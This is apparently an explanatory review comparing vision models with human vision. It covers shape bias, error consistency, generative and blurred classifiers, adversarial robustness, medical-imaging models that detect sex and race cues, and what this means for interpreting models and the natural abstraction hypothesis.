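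In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, on about four billion images and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. One version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest on record at the time. A much smaller vision transformer trained on 14 million images has a shape bias of 42%. The two models differ in size, data and other details, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the increase.

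CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, also combines several changes. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why its answers resembled people's more than other models' answers did. They used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this did not make the network more robust. CLIP's training objective also gave poor results when the image network was a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer. The benefit seems to require both the training objective and the transformer.

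### Making the same mistakes

Accuracy and shape bias both leave out which pictures a model gets wrong. Two observers who each get 90% right may fail on the same tenth of the pictures or on entirely different ones. Error consistency measures this. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

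Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which the observers are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. Suppose each observer is right 95% of the time, so that $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 90.5%. If they never fail on the same picture, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is still 90%, but $\kappa$ is −0.05. If half of each observer's errors fall on pictures that the other also gets wrong, $\kappa$ is 0.47, and if all of them do, it is 1.

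Across the 17 sets, average error consistency is 0.43 between two people and 0.21 between a person and an ordinary ResNet-50. Most models agreed much better with one another than with people, whatever their architecture or objective. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models trained on similar photographs learn the same shortcuts. As evidence, they report that two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on its stylised version, made less similar errors than two quite different networks trained on the same photographs.

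Larger training sets narrowed the gap with people on only some of the tests. More accurate models' errors were also more human-like on sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures, but not on the other twelve test sets, where the best models had overtaken people.

Error consistency is a stricter measure than shape bias, but it records only whether each answer is right. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network classifies it as a knife, the two count as agreeing. The measure therefore shows whether two observers tend to get the same pictures wrong, but gives much less information about which categories they confuse.

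### Classifying by generating

By 2023 the most human-like scores came from models that nobody had trained to classify. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used three systems that produce pictures from written descriptions: Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which learn to remove noise from images, and Parti, which builds a picture piece by piece. To classify a picture with one of the noise-removing models, they added noise to it and had the model restore it once for each category, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The category whose restorations came closest to the original was the answer:

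$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\, w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, k, t) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is the picture with noise level $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the restored picture for category $k$, and $w_t$ is the weight given to each noise level. The table lists the results alongside those of other models, with accuracy averaged over the 17 sets of altered pictures.

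| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.26 | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 0.23 | 58% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| CLIP, one prompt per category | 80% | 0.26 | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per category | 57% | 0.28 | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.21 | 56% |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 0.24 | 57% |
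| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.18 | 43% |

Imagen's preference for shape is slightly stronger than the average person's, and its errors were the most human-like of any model tested up to then. Jaini and colleagues mention that human vision may also rely on a generative process, an idea that goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. But the table also shows that shape bias and error consistency with people are only loosely connected. Parti's shape bias is close to a person's, but its error consistency is barely above that of an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP's shape bias drops by 23 points when it receives more prompts, while its errors become slightly more like people's.

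Jaini and colleagues noticed that the restored pictures usually lacked texture, and suspected that learning to remove noise makes a model rely on coarse structure. Across 60 models, shape bias and accuracy on blurred pictures correlated at 0.59. They then added the same type of noise to the training images of a ResNet-50, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. Adding it to the test images as well raised shape bias to 78%, but the network became less accurate, and its errors resembled people's less than an ordinary ResNet-50's did.

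### Blurring the test images

A simpler difference between Imagen and most other classifiers was the size of the input. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, the size Imagen's base model works with. Shrinking removes fine detail, so it acts as a low-pass filter. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this step alone could explain the result. They filtered the test pictures given to an OpenCLIP model (an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images) without changing the model's weights.

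| Pictures given to OpenCLIP | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| Shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Blurred | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

Blurring gave the model the same shape bias and accuracy as people, and closed more than half of the gap in error consistency. It required no generative objective or further training. The method worked for almost every model Wolff and colleagues tried. Even a ResNet-101, an ordinary convolutional network, reached a shape bias of 80% on blurred pictures, slightly more than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise. Stronger blur always raised shape bias further, but error consistency peaked and then declined.

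Blurring pictures during training is less effective. When Hermann and colleagues used it alone, it raised a ResNet-50's shape bias only from 19.5% to 25.2%. Wolff and colleagues cite networks whose error consistency stayed below 0.2 after training on blurred pictures. They suggest that these networks become robust to blur and so stop making the errors that blur causes in people. More elaborate schedules can do better. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also used low-pass filtering in training, and Wolff and colleagues describe its shape bias as competitive with the best.

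To check whether any other filter would work better than blur, Wolff and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the filter that maximised error consistency. It found another low-pass filter, which scored 0.38. The researchers fitted the filter's 12,544 adjustable numbers to fewer than 12,000 pictures and held none back for testing, so they treat this score as an upper bound on the error consistency a filter can achieve.

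The resizing explanation is convincing for Imagen but less complete for the other two generators, which received pictures of 256 and 512 pixels and still had shape biases of 92% and 93%. They may suppress fine detail in some other way, or their training may have given them a real bias toward shape.

The blurred and unblurred tests used the same network, with the same learned features, including any that respond to patterns people can't see. Blur only removed the information that activates some of those features. If a shape bias of 60% were evidence of non-human categories, a shape bias of 96% could not be evidence that the network lacked them. Shape bias describes a model's answers to a particular set of pictures, and two systems can answer similarly because they receive similar information, even if one could use much more.

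### The filter in the eye

Blur may make models more human-like because people also see a filtered version of the picture. The eye's lens spreads light slightly, and early visual processing weakens some patterns more than others. Psychologists measure the overall effect by finding the faintest contrast at which people can see stripes of different widths. The contrast sensitivity function gives the inverse of that threshold for each width. When people have plenty of time, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. As exposures get shorter, sensitivity shifts towards wider stripes, until the visual system behaves much like a low-pass filter.

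Wolff and colleagues used published measurements from 1979 to estimate this function for the 200 milliseconds that people had in the experiments. The Gaussian blur that fitted it best, with more weight given to the coarse patterns that dominate natural images, had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, or a thirtieth of a degree at the viewing distance in the experiments. The same blur had maximised error consistency. When they filtered the pictures with the sensitivity function itself, error consistency was 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur. This agreement is good evidence for their explanation because the two estimates come from different kinds of data, one from detecting stripes and the other from recognising objects.

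If they are right, part of the gap between people and networks comes from the experiment. People had a fifth of a second to look at a small picture, while the network received every pixel at full precision. Wolff and colleagues point out that longer exposures would make the comparison difficult, since people would make few errors and move their eyes around the picture. But brief exposure is unlikely to be the only reason people prefer shape, because young children extend a new word to objects of the same shape even when they have the objects in front of them.

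### Why a perfect classifier can't err like a person

In the blurring experiments, the model's errors became more like people's as its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because error consistency ($\kappa$) can't be high when a model is much more accurate than people. If a person is right on 72% of the pictures and a model is right on all of them, they agree on 72%, which is what chance predicts, so $\kappa$ is 0. If the model is right on 95%, $\kappa$ is highest when all of its errors fall on pictures the person also gets wrong. Observed agreement ($c_{\text{obs}}$) is then 77%, agreement expected by chance ($c_{\text{exp}}$) is 69.8%, and $\kappa$ is only 0.24.

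Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest error consistency a model could reach at each level of accuracy on the 17 sets. This limit peaks at 0.674, at 67% accuracy, and falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. The peak is higher than the 0.43 between two people because each person makes some mistakes that others don't, so a model that followed the majority would match each person better than people match one another.

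A low score can therefore mean that a model sees differently or that it sees better. Wolff and colleagues think the formula isn't the only source of the conflict, since a model that outperforms people must be using information that people don't use. That seems right for pictures where the information was in principle available to both. But some of this extra information may be fine detail that anyone could see with a longer look or a magnifying glass, so it isn't necessarily beyond our understanding.

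### Changing only the objective

Imagen and OpenCLIP differ in size, data and architecture as well as in their objectives, so comparing them can't settle whether learning to generate images makes a model more human-like. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the objective alone. They used a type of network whose outputs can serve both as scores for the labels and as an estimate of how probable the image itself is. The training objective then has two parts:

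$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first part rewards the network for giving the right label $y$ to an image $x$, as in ordinary classification. The second rewards it for assigning higher probability to real images than to artificial ones. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance, with 0 for pure classification and 1 for pure image modelling. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained eleven networks that differed only in $\alpha$.

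Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$ and reached nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. The researchers' explanation is that local texture is often enough to choose a label, but judging whether a whole image is plausible requires information about how its parts fit together. They also gradually adjusted the cue-conflict images to raise the probability each network assigned to them. This increased shape bias when $\alpha$ was 0.3 or more and had almost no effect on the pure classifier. So the training objective can raise shape bias without blur, though by itself it left these networks well below Imagen's 99%.

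A mixture matched people best on all six comparisons, which included judgements of glossiness and of which pictures look alike. The best $\alpha$ ranged from 0.3, for relying on the same parts of an image as people, to 0.8, for being uncertain about the same pictures. On tests that involve naming objects, the mixture's advantage over the pure classifier is more informative than its advantage over a network with $\alpha$ at 1, because that network never learns from labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues left it out of the detailed shape-bias analysis for this reason.

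### Changing the question

Words can change the shape-bias score of a vision-language model, which connects an image network to a language model and answers questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models from 2023 and 2024 on the cue-conflict images. Most relied more on shape than on texture. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%.

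Asking a model to identify the texture or the shape changed its shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues also had a language model search for more effective wordings. The shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how many images it labelled by either cue. Because the search used the test images, the range might be narrower on new ones. Moving models towards texture was generally easier than moving them further towards shape. In the original cue-conflict study, people's shape bias also fell, from 96% to about 70%, when they were told to ignore shape.

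These models must represent both cues, because rewording the question can shift their answer from one to the other, but a single answer often doesn't show this. The three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues examined put nearly all their confidence in one option. For one of them, the second most probable option was not the conflicting cue 70.7% of the time. When that model chose "cat" for a cat with elephant skin, its second choice usually wouldn't be "elephant". To find evidence that it had represented the elephant skin, one would have to ask a different question or look inside the network.

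### Accuracy and resemblance to primate vision

Other measures of similarity to people have fallen as classifiers have improved. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) used recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, the brain area that Guo and colleagues also studied. They measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the neurons' responses to the same pictures. Up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 70%, more accurate networks predicted the responses better, and the best explained about half of the variation. Above 70%, more accurate networks predicted them less well. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 model that outperformed people on ImageNet matched the neurons only about as well as a small network from 2019.

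Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they studied which parts of a picture matter. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the regions they thought most useful for recognising an object. The researchers compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest to people, accounting for about half of the variation in their maps. More accurate models matched people much less closely, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

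This decline can't be a by-product of the error-consistency formula, since neither comparison uses it. But the maps come from the network's gradients, which often look like noise unless the network is adversarially trained, so a network might use the same parts of the object as people and still produce a poor map. The comparison with neural recordings doesn't have this problem, but it measures only one form of similarity, which is how well a linear formula can convert one system's activity into the other's.

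Both declines can also be reversed. Linsley and colleagues describe a training method, Harmonization, that rewards a network for matching people's importance maps as well as for choosing the right label. It made networks decide more like people and match the monkey neurons better. The drift away from human vision therefore results from what developers have chosen to optimise, and accurate networks can learn to use evidence that people recognise.

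Models can also be compared with people on similarity judgements, in which people choose the odd one out from a set of pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work by Muttenthaler and others as finding that the training objective and data affect agreement with these judgements more than architecture does. They also cite a 2024 study in which diffusion models of the same family as Stable Diffusion matched people's judgements no better than standard ImageNet classifiers did. Evidently, a near-human shape bias doesn't guarantee that a model's similarity judgements will match people's.

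### Shape bias without robustness

A network with a strong preference for shape may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. An attacker doesn't have to redraw an object's outline, which would take a visible change. Any change that moves the network's score is enough, and a network that follows shape in a cue conflict may still be sensitive to many other features. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, for example, networks trained to rely less on texture still treated noise-like images as equivalent to photographs.

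Blur shows why the two properties can separate. Wolff and colleagues measured the preferences and errors of their blurred models, not their resistance to attack, but one can calculate what the filter would do to a perturbation. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the strength of a striped pattern by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the distance in pixels from one stripe to the next. With $\sigma$ at 2.5, stripes four pixels apart practically disappear, and stripes eight pixels apart keep 15% of their strength. Stripes 32 pixels apart keep 89%. An attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the gradient calculation and put the perturbation into the coarse patterns that survive. This may take a larger budget, but nothing in the filter stops the attack from working on the unchanged network behind it.

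Scale has also improved robustness far less than shape bias. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and up to 300 million artificial images in the same style. Their best network correctly labelled 74% of attacked images when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, compared with the previous record of 71%. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier scored 75.3% under the same limit.

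To see how far scaling could go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to their results:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the error measure, $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. As the network and the training set grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ remains. With artificial images as good as real ones, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time about 3,000 years. Their best network had needed a little over $10^{21}$ operations. These estimates assume 2024 training methods, and a better method could change them.

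In a small test, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark, where a network's answer can count as wrong even if people would give the same one. The comparison still favours people in one respect, because the attacker designed every image to fool the network, not them.

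## Predictive patterns in medical images that experts had not seen

Adversarial perturbations and cue-conflict images are artificial, and a network might never be given anything like them in ordinary use. But several networks have predicted facts about patients from unaltered medical images in which specialists could see no sign of those facts. ImageNet's labels come from people looking at the pictures, whereas a patient's sex comes from the medical record, so a network can learn to predict it whether or not anyone can see it in the image.

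### Sex from photographs of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained convolutional networks on nearly 1.8 million photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from a British health study and 999 from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97 in both groups, meaning that a randomly chosen man had a 97% chance of getting a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give 50%. The networks' estimates of the British patients' ages were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. A network might use age and sex to estimate other things, such as blood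 pressure, and Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) investigated this possibility in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*.

Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that produce a heat map with each prediction, showing which parts of the eye mattered. Ophthalmologists examined the maps without knowing what the networks were predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But they don't show whether the networks used the disc's size, its colour or the sharpness of its edge. These networks were also weaker than the ones that scored 0.97, which may have used other parts of the image.

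### Race from X-rays and scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category rather than a biological one. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved an AUC (area under the ROC curve) between 0.94 and 0.99. Networks trained on one hospital's X-rays achieved at least 0.91 on another's, so they weren't relying only on patterns specific to one hospital.

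Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested this with three radiologists who each had more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. The radiologists judged 480 X-rays and did barely better than guessing on race, although they did fairly well on sex. For the same X-rays, a simple classifier attached to a network trained on images and medical reports identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The radiologists didn't know the cue, but they had no practice at the task and might have been able to learn it.

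To check whether the networks might be inferring race from something simpler, Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict race from each candidate factor without the image.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diseases recorded for the patient | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
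| Mammogram (breast X-ray) | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |

Bone density was another possible explanation, because some studies report that it differs on average between Black and White patients. Bone is among the brightest parts of an X-ray, so the researchers clipped the brightest pixels. The networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95, although some bone may have remained visible. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which is harder to reconcile with the other results. Balancing the diseases may have removed a real clue, or it may have left fewer images to learn from.

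The researchers also filtered the X-rays. Removing fine detail lowered the networks' scores substantially only once the picture was badly degraded. With coarse structure removed instead, the scores stayed high even after all recognisable anatomy had disappeared and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. Noise and blurring did more harm, reducing the AUC to 0.74–0.80 and 0.64–0.72 respectively. At a resolution of only 4 by 4 pixels, the AUC was still better than chance.

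The cue did not depend on any single part of the body. Covering any one square of a 3-by-3 grid made little difference, and in most cases one square alone was almost as good as the whole image. Much the same information seems to be available in many places and at many scales. The difficulty of seeing the cue therefore doesn't come from having to combine distant parts of the image, which Buckner suggested some features might require.

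Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on the filtered images, so each network could learn whatever clues were left. A network trained on ordinary X-rays might use only a few of those clues.

### Effects of the equipment and the patients

Some of the information may come from how hospitals make the images. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, kept only the number of pixels of each shade of grey in an X-ray. These counts contain no anatomy, yet the best model used them to predict whether a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.77.

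Shades of grey depend on the machine's settings as well as the patient's body. Burns and colleagues therefore repeated the test with one model of X-ray machine, a fixed tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Networks given the whole image still scored 0.99. Those given only the grey counts had erratic results. They scored 0.75 with the voltage fixed, but 0.40 with both settings controlled, which is worse than guessing. Differences in voltage and exposure can't account for the success of the full-image networks, though they may contribute to the signal in the grey counts.

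The groups of patients also differ in sex and age. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes two of the datasets that Gichoya and colleagues used. In one, 60% of the Black patients were women, compared with 43% of the White patients. The Black patients were several years younger on average in both datasets. A network could use these differences to predict race, but the table above suggests that they would not help much.

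Networks trained to find disease contain much less information about race than networks trained to predict race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to diagnose chest diseases, froze it, and fitted a race classifier to its internal features. The classifier's AUC was 0.64 on X-rays from the same source and 0.62 on X-rays from elsewhere. They also cite work by Glocker and others in which diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet. A pattern that a network can easily learn from an image can therefore have little place in the ontology of a network trained for another task.

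Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race on outside X-rays from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for diagnosis hardly changed (0.742 to 0.738). On X-rays from the original source, cropping had no effect on race prediction. Sutariya and Petersen also mention a study by Lotter, which found that technical factors such as the angle of view were major contributors to the race signal. On present evidence, part of this signal is an artefact of how hospitals take X-rays, and the rest is unexplained.

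### Naming a cue and teaching it

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to identify the cue to a person's sex in retinal photographs and then teach it to people. They trained a convolutional network to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. With so little data, it scored only 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another.

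Next the researchers looked for hints about what the network had learned. Heat maps highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels. They also altered photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". Photographs altered toward "male" gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. From these observations the researchers wrote down 14 measurable differences, such as "the optic disc is larger in men".

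They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and found nine significant differences. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five were still significant.

| Marker | Men | Women | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the vessel network | 349 | 333 | 0.30 |
| Vessel branches | 351 | 335 | 0.27 |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.24 |
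| Total length of vessels | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.21 |
| Upper quadrant nearest the temple covered by vessels | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.19 |

The size of the optic disc differed by 0.71 standard deviations in the first set of photographs but by only 0.12 in the second, a difference that was not significant.

Finally, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes with a short illustrated presentation on the markers and 50 practice pairs, seeing the correct answer after each pair. Afterwards they judged 100 pairs again without feedback.

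| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group was significantly better than chance beforehand, and both improved by about 14 percentage points. The ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sorting day-old chicks by sex, which was thought to take long experience. Then researchers described one telling feature to novices, who went on to do as well as professionals.

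The people's scores can be compared directly with the network's, because an AUC is also the probability of choosing correctly from a random pair. People chose correctly about 66% of the time, and the network they had learned from had AUCs of 66% and 73% on its two test sets. Delavari and colleagues take this as consistent with people having acquired everything the network had learned, but they don't report whether people and the network got the same pairs wrong.

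The sizes of the differences allow a rough check on how much the five markers can explain. If a marker follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, choosing the eye with the more male value is right with probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Used alone, the markers would give between 55% and 58%. If all five were independent, the best combination would give 65%. They aren't independent, because an eye with more vessel branches will usually have more nodes and a greater total length too. Using only the number of nodes and the brightness around the disc gives 61%.

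People did slightly better than either figure. They may have learned something from the practice pairs that isn't on the list of markers, or the test pairs may have been easier than average. Everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

People learned far less than the photographs contain. Their score of 66% is about a third of the way from guessing to the 97% that Poplin and colleagues reached with about 540 times as many training images. Measurements chosen from clinical knowledge may do better. Delavari and colleagues report that Yamashita and others combined several of them to classify sex with 77.9% accuracy, though that study tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. The retinal sex cue is thus partly a concept that people lacked and could learn in a quarter of an hour, but the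 rest of it is still unexplained.

### Exaggerating one attribute at a time

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used an image generator to find candidate hypotheses, because researchers can list only the ones they think of. They took a classifier that performed well at a medical task and trained a generator to reproduce the same kind of image, rewarding it when its copy resembled the original and received the same prediction from the classifier. The generator therefore had to reproduce the details that affected the classifier's prediction, including subtle ones.

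The generator represents each image as a list of numbers that control its appearance. The researchers raised and lowered these one at a time and recorded how much the classifier's output changed. They kept the numbers that most often changed the output by more than 0.15 and rejected any whose effect had a different direction on different images. For each remaining number, they produced versions of real images with the attribute it controls exaggerated or reduced. A panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers then discussed what had changed and why it might help the classifier.

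The method covered eight predictions from photographs of the retina and the front of the eye, and from chest X-rays. The table shows some of the results.

| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes reaching in from the edge of the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
| High blood sugar | Paler edges of the eyelids | Possible new sign, perhaps of gland disease linked to diabetes |
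| Male | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina | Contradicts earlier research; may be peculiar to the dataset |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker and denser eyeliner | Confounder |
| Black patient | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |
| Black patient | Smaller upper lungs | Probable confounder |
| Black patient | Lower collarbones relative to the lungs | Probable confounder |

Eyeliner is the easiest of these patterns to explain in human terms. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner, so eyeliner helps to predict low haemoglobin despite having no causal connection to it. The classifier used a feature that people already recognise, but for a purpose that no doctor would have considered.

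Collarbone position is an attribute that is easy to describe but hard to explain. It depends partly on whether the patient was standing or lying in bed for the X-ray. The panel expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays, and therefore higher collarbones, but the classifier associated higher collarbones with patients who were not Black. The panel suspected that the dataset's unusual mix of bedside and standard X-rays was responsible.

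If an image contains many overlapping clues, a network may use conspicuous bones when they are available and something else when they aren't. The bone result can therefore be consistent with the finding by Gichoya and colleagues that networks could do without the brightest pixels. The panel warned against reading the bone attribute as a biological difference between races, since environment and other unmeasured factors could produce it.

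Lang and colleagues asked the panel to interpret the attributes, not to learn to make the predictions, so there are no before-and-after scores to compare with the ophthalmologists'. Showing that each attribute changes a classifier's output also doesn't establish how much of its accuracy the attributes explain together. The generator can also produce unrealistic images. It works best on standardised images such as X-rays, and has much more difficulty with photographs that have varied backgrounds and poses, like those in ImageNet.

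Faint patterns are also a problem for other methods. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, reviews programs that search retinal images for anything abnormal. These programs recover established signs of disease, especially those with strong contrast and clear outlines, but have difficulty with less distinct ones.

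For some of the attributes that Lang and colleagues found, animations made the change in the image visible, but experts could neither describe it clearly nor explain it. These are the most foreign patterns in the medical studies. People might still learn to recognise them from examples with feedback, as they can learn to recognise a face without being able to describe it.

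## What the evidence implies for translating a vision model's knowledge

If experts can see a pattern but can't describe it, any explanation in words will leave something out. Ilyas and colleagues argued more generally that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". An explanation is meaningful if people can understand it, and faithful if it identifies what produced the model's output.

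The claim is partly a criticism of methods that make explanations look sensible. Some methods build in an assumption about how a good explanation should look, such as that a heat map should be smooth. The resulting map may highlight a dog's head, but Ilyas and colleagues argue that such methods hide features that help the network predict the label.

In the two-feature example, the most accurate classifier adds a robust measurement, $x_1$, to forty times a fragile one, $x_2$. For an average image of the first class, $x_1$ contributes 1 point and $x_2$ contributes 4, so an explanation that mentions only $x_1$ leaves out four fifths of the score. An explanation that mentions both is faithful, but whether it is meaningful depends on what $x_2$ measures.

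The weak point of the claim is that a feature can be fragile and still easy to explain, like the slightly darker bottom row in the imaginary ship photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore need the further premise that people can't understand the non-robust features real networks use. In experiments, people did read small perturbations poorly, but the experimenters didn't try to teach them how.

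Removing non-robust features may not be enough to make a network's features familiar to people. People had trouble recognising many late-stage metamers even from adversarially trained networks, and robust networks matched individual people's category choices less often than other people did. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that no method applied after training can make a network's features familiar just by leaving out the unfamiliar ones.

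### The conclusion and the evidence for it

Translating a vision model's knowledge might require stating its conclusion, such as "there is a cat in this picture", or the evidence behind it. An image classifier's conclusion hardly needs translating, because people chose the labels. The label can still mislead, because the network may not label exactly the same images "cat" as we would. Its labels and ours can agree almost perfectly on ordinary photographs but differ on altered ones, much as "green" and "grue" agree on every emerald examined so far. But we can measure how often the label is right on a given kind of photograph.

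When a model's answers can be checked against known outcomes, evidence that it uses non-human features often doesn't matter. Researchers could compare the retinal network's answers with patients' records, and a farmer can trust a chick sexer who has a good track record but can't explain how they do it.

The evidence behind a model's conclusion matters most when nobody can check the conclusion, as when a doctored camera keeps the SmartVault's owner from seeing what happened. A reporter's accuracy on simple scenes supports its answer about the doctored one only if the same evidence is present in both and means the same thing. Judging that requires some knowledge of the evidence.

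Evidence about which features a model uses can also reveal a weakness that its accuracy doesn't show. Blood tests can check the classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye, but a good score wouldn't show that it relied partly on eyeliner. Someone who knows about the eyeliner can predict that the classifier will do worse at a clinic that asks patients to remove their make-up.

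A partial account of the evidence behind a model's label may be enough. Someone using a classifier on tissue slides may only need to know that the pattern behind the label is easily lost, not which pattern it is. Mouton and colleagues found that noise and blur sharply reduce accuracy, and a warning about this doesn't need to name any features.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

How much translation the evidence needs depends on how far a network's concepts are from ours, and on whether better models come closer. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that many of the concepts will match. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from 2021, splits it into three claims:

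1. The physical world is easy to summarise, because only a little of the information in an object matters far away from it.
2. The summaries that keep this information are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Many different kinds of learning system will arrive at the same summaries.

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation summarises them well enough to predict how it will turn its neighbours. If a vision model represents the same summaries that people use, a translator only has to find them.

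The post also reports John Maxwell's distinction between two versions of the hypothesis. In the stronger version, there is one natural set of abstractions, on which people and machines should both converge. In the weaker version, there is a limited range of useful abstractions, and different learners may choose different ones. A network could then have concepts that we lack, but a search through the limited range would have a good chance of finding ones that match ours.

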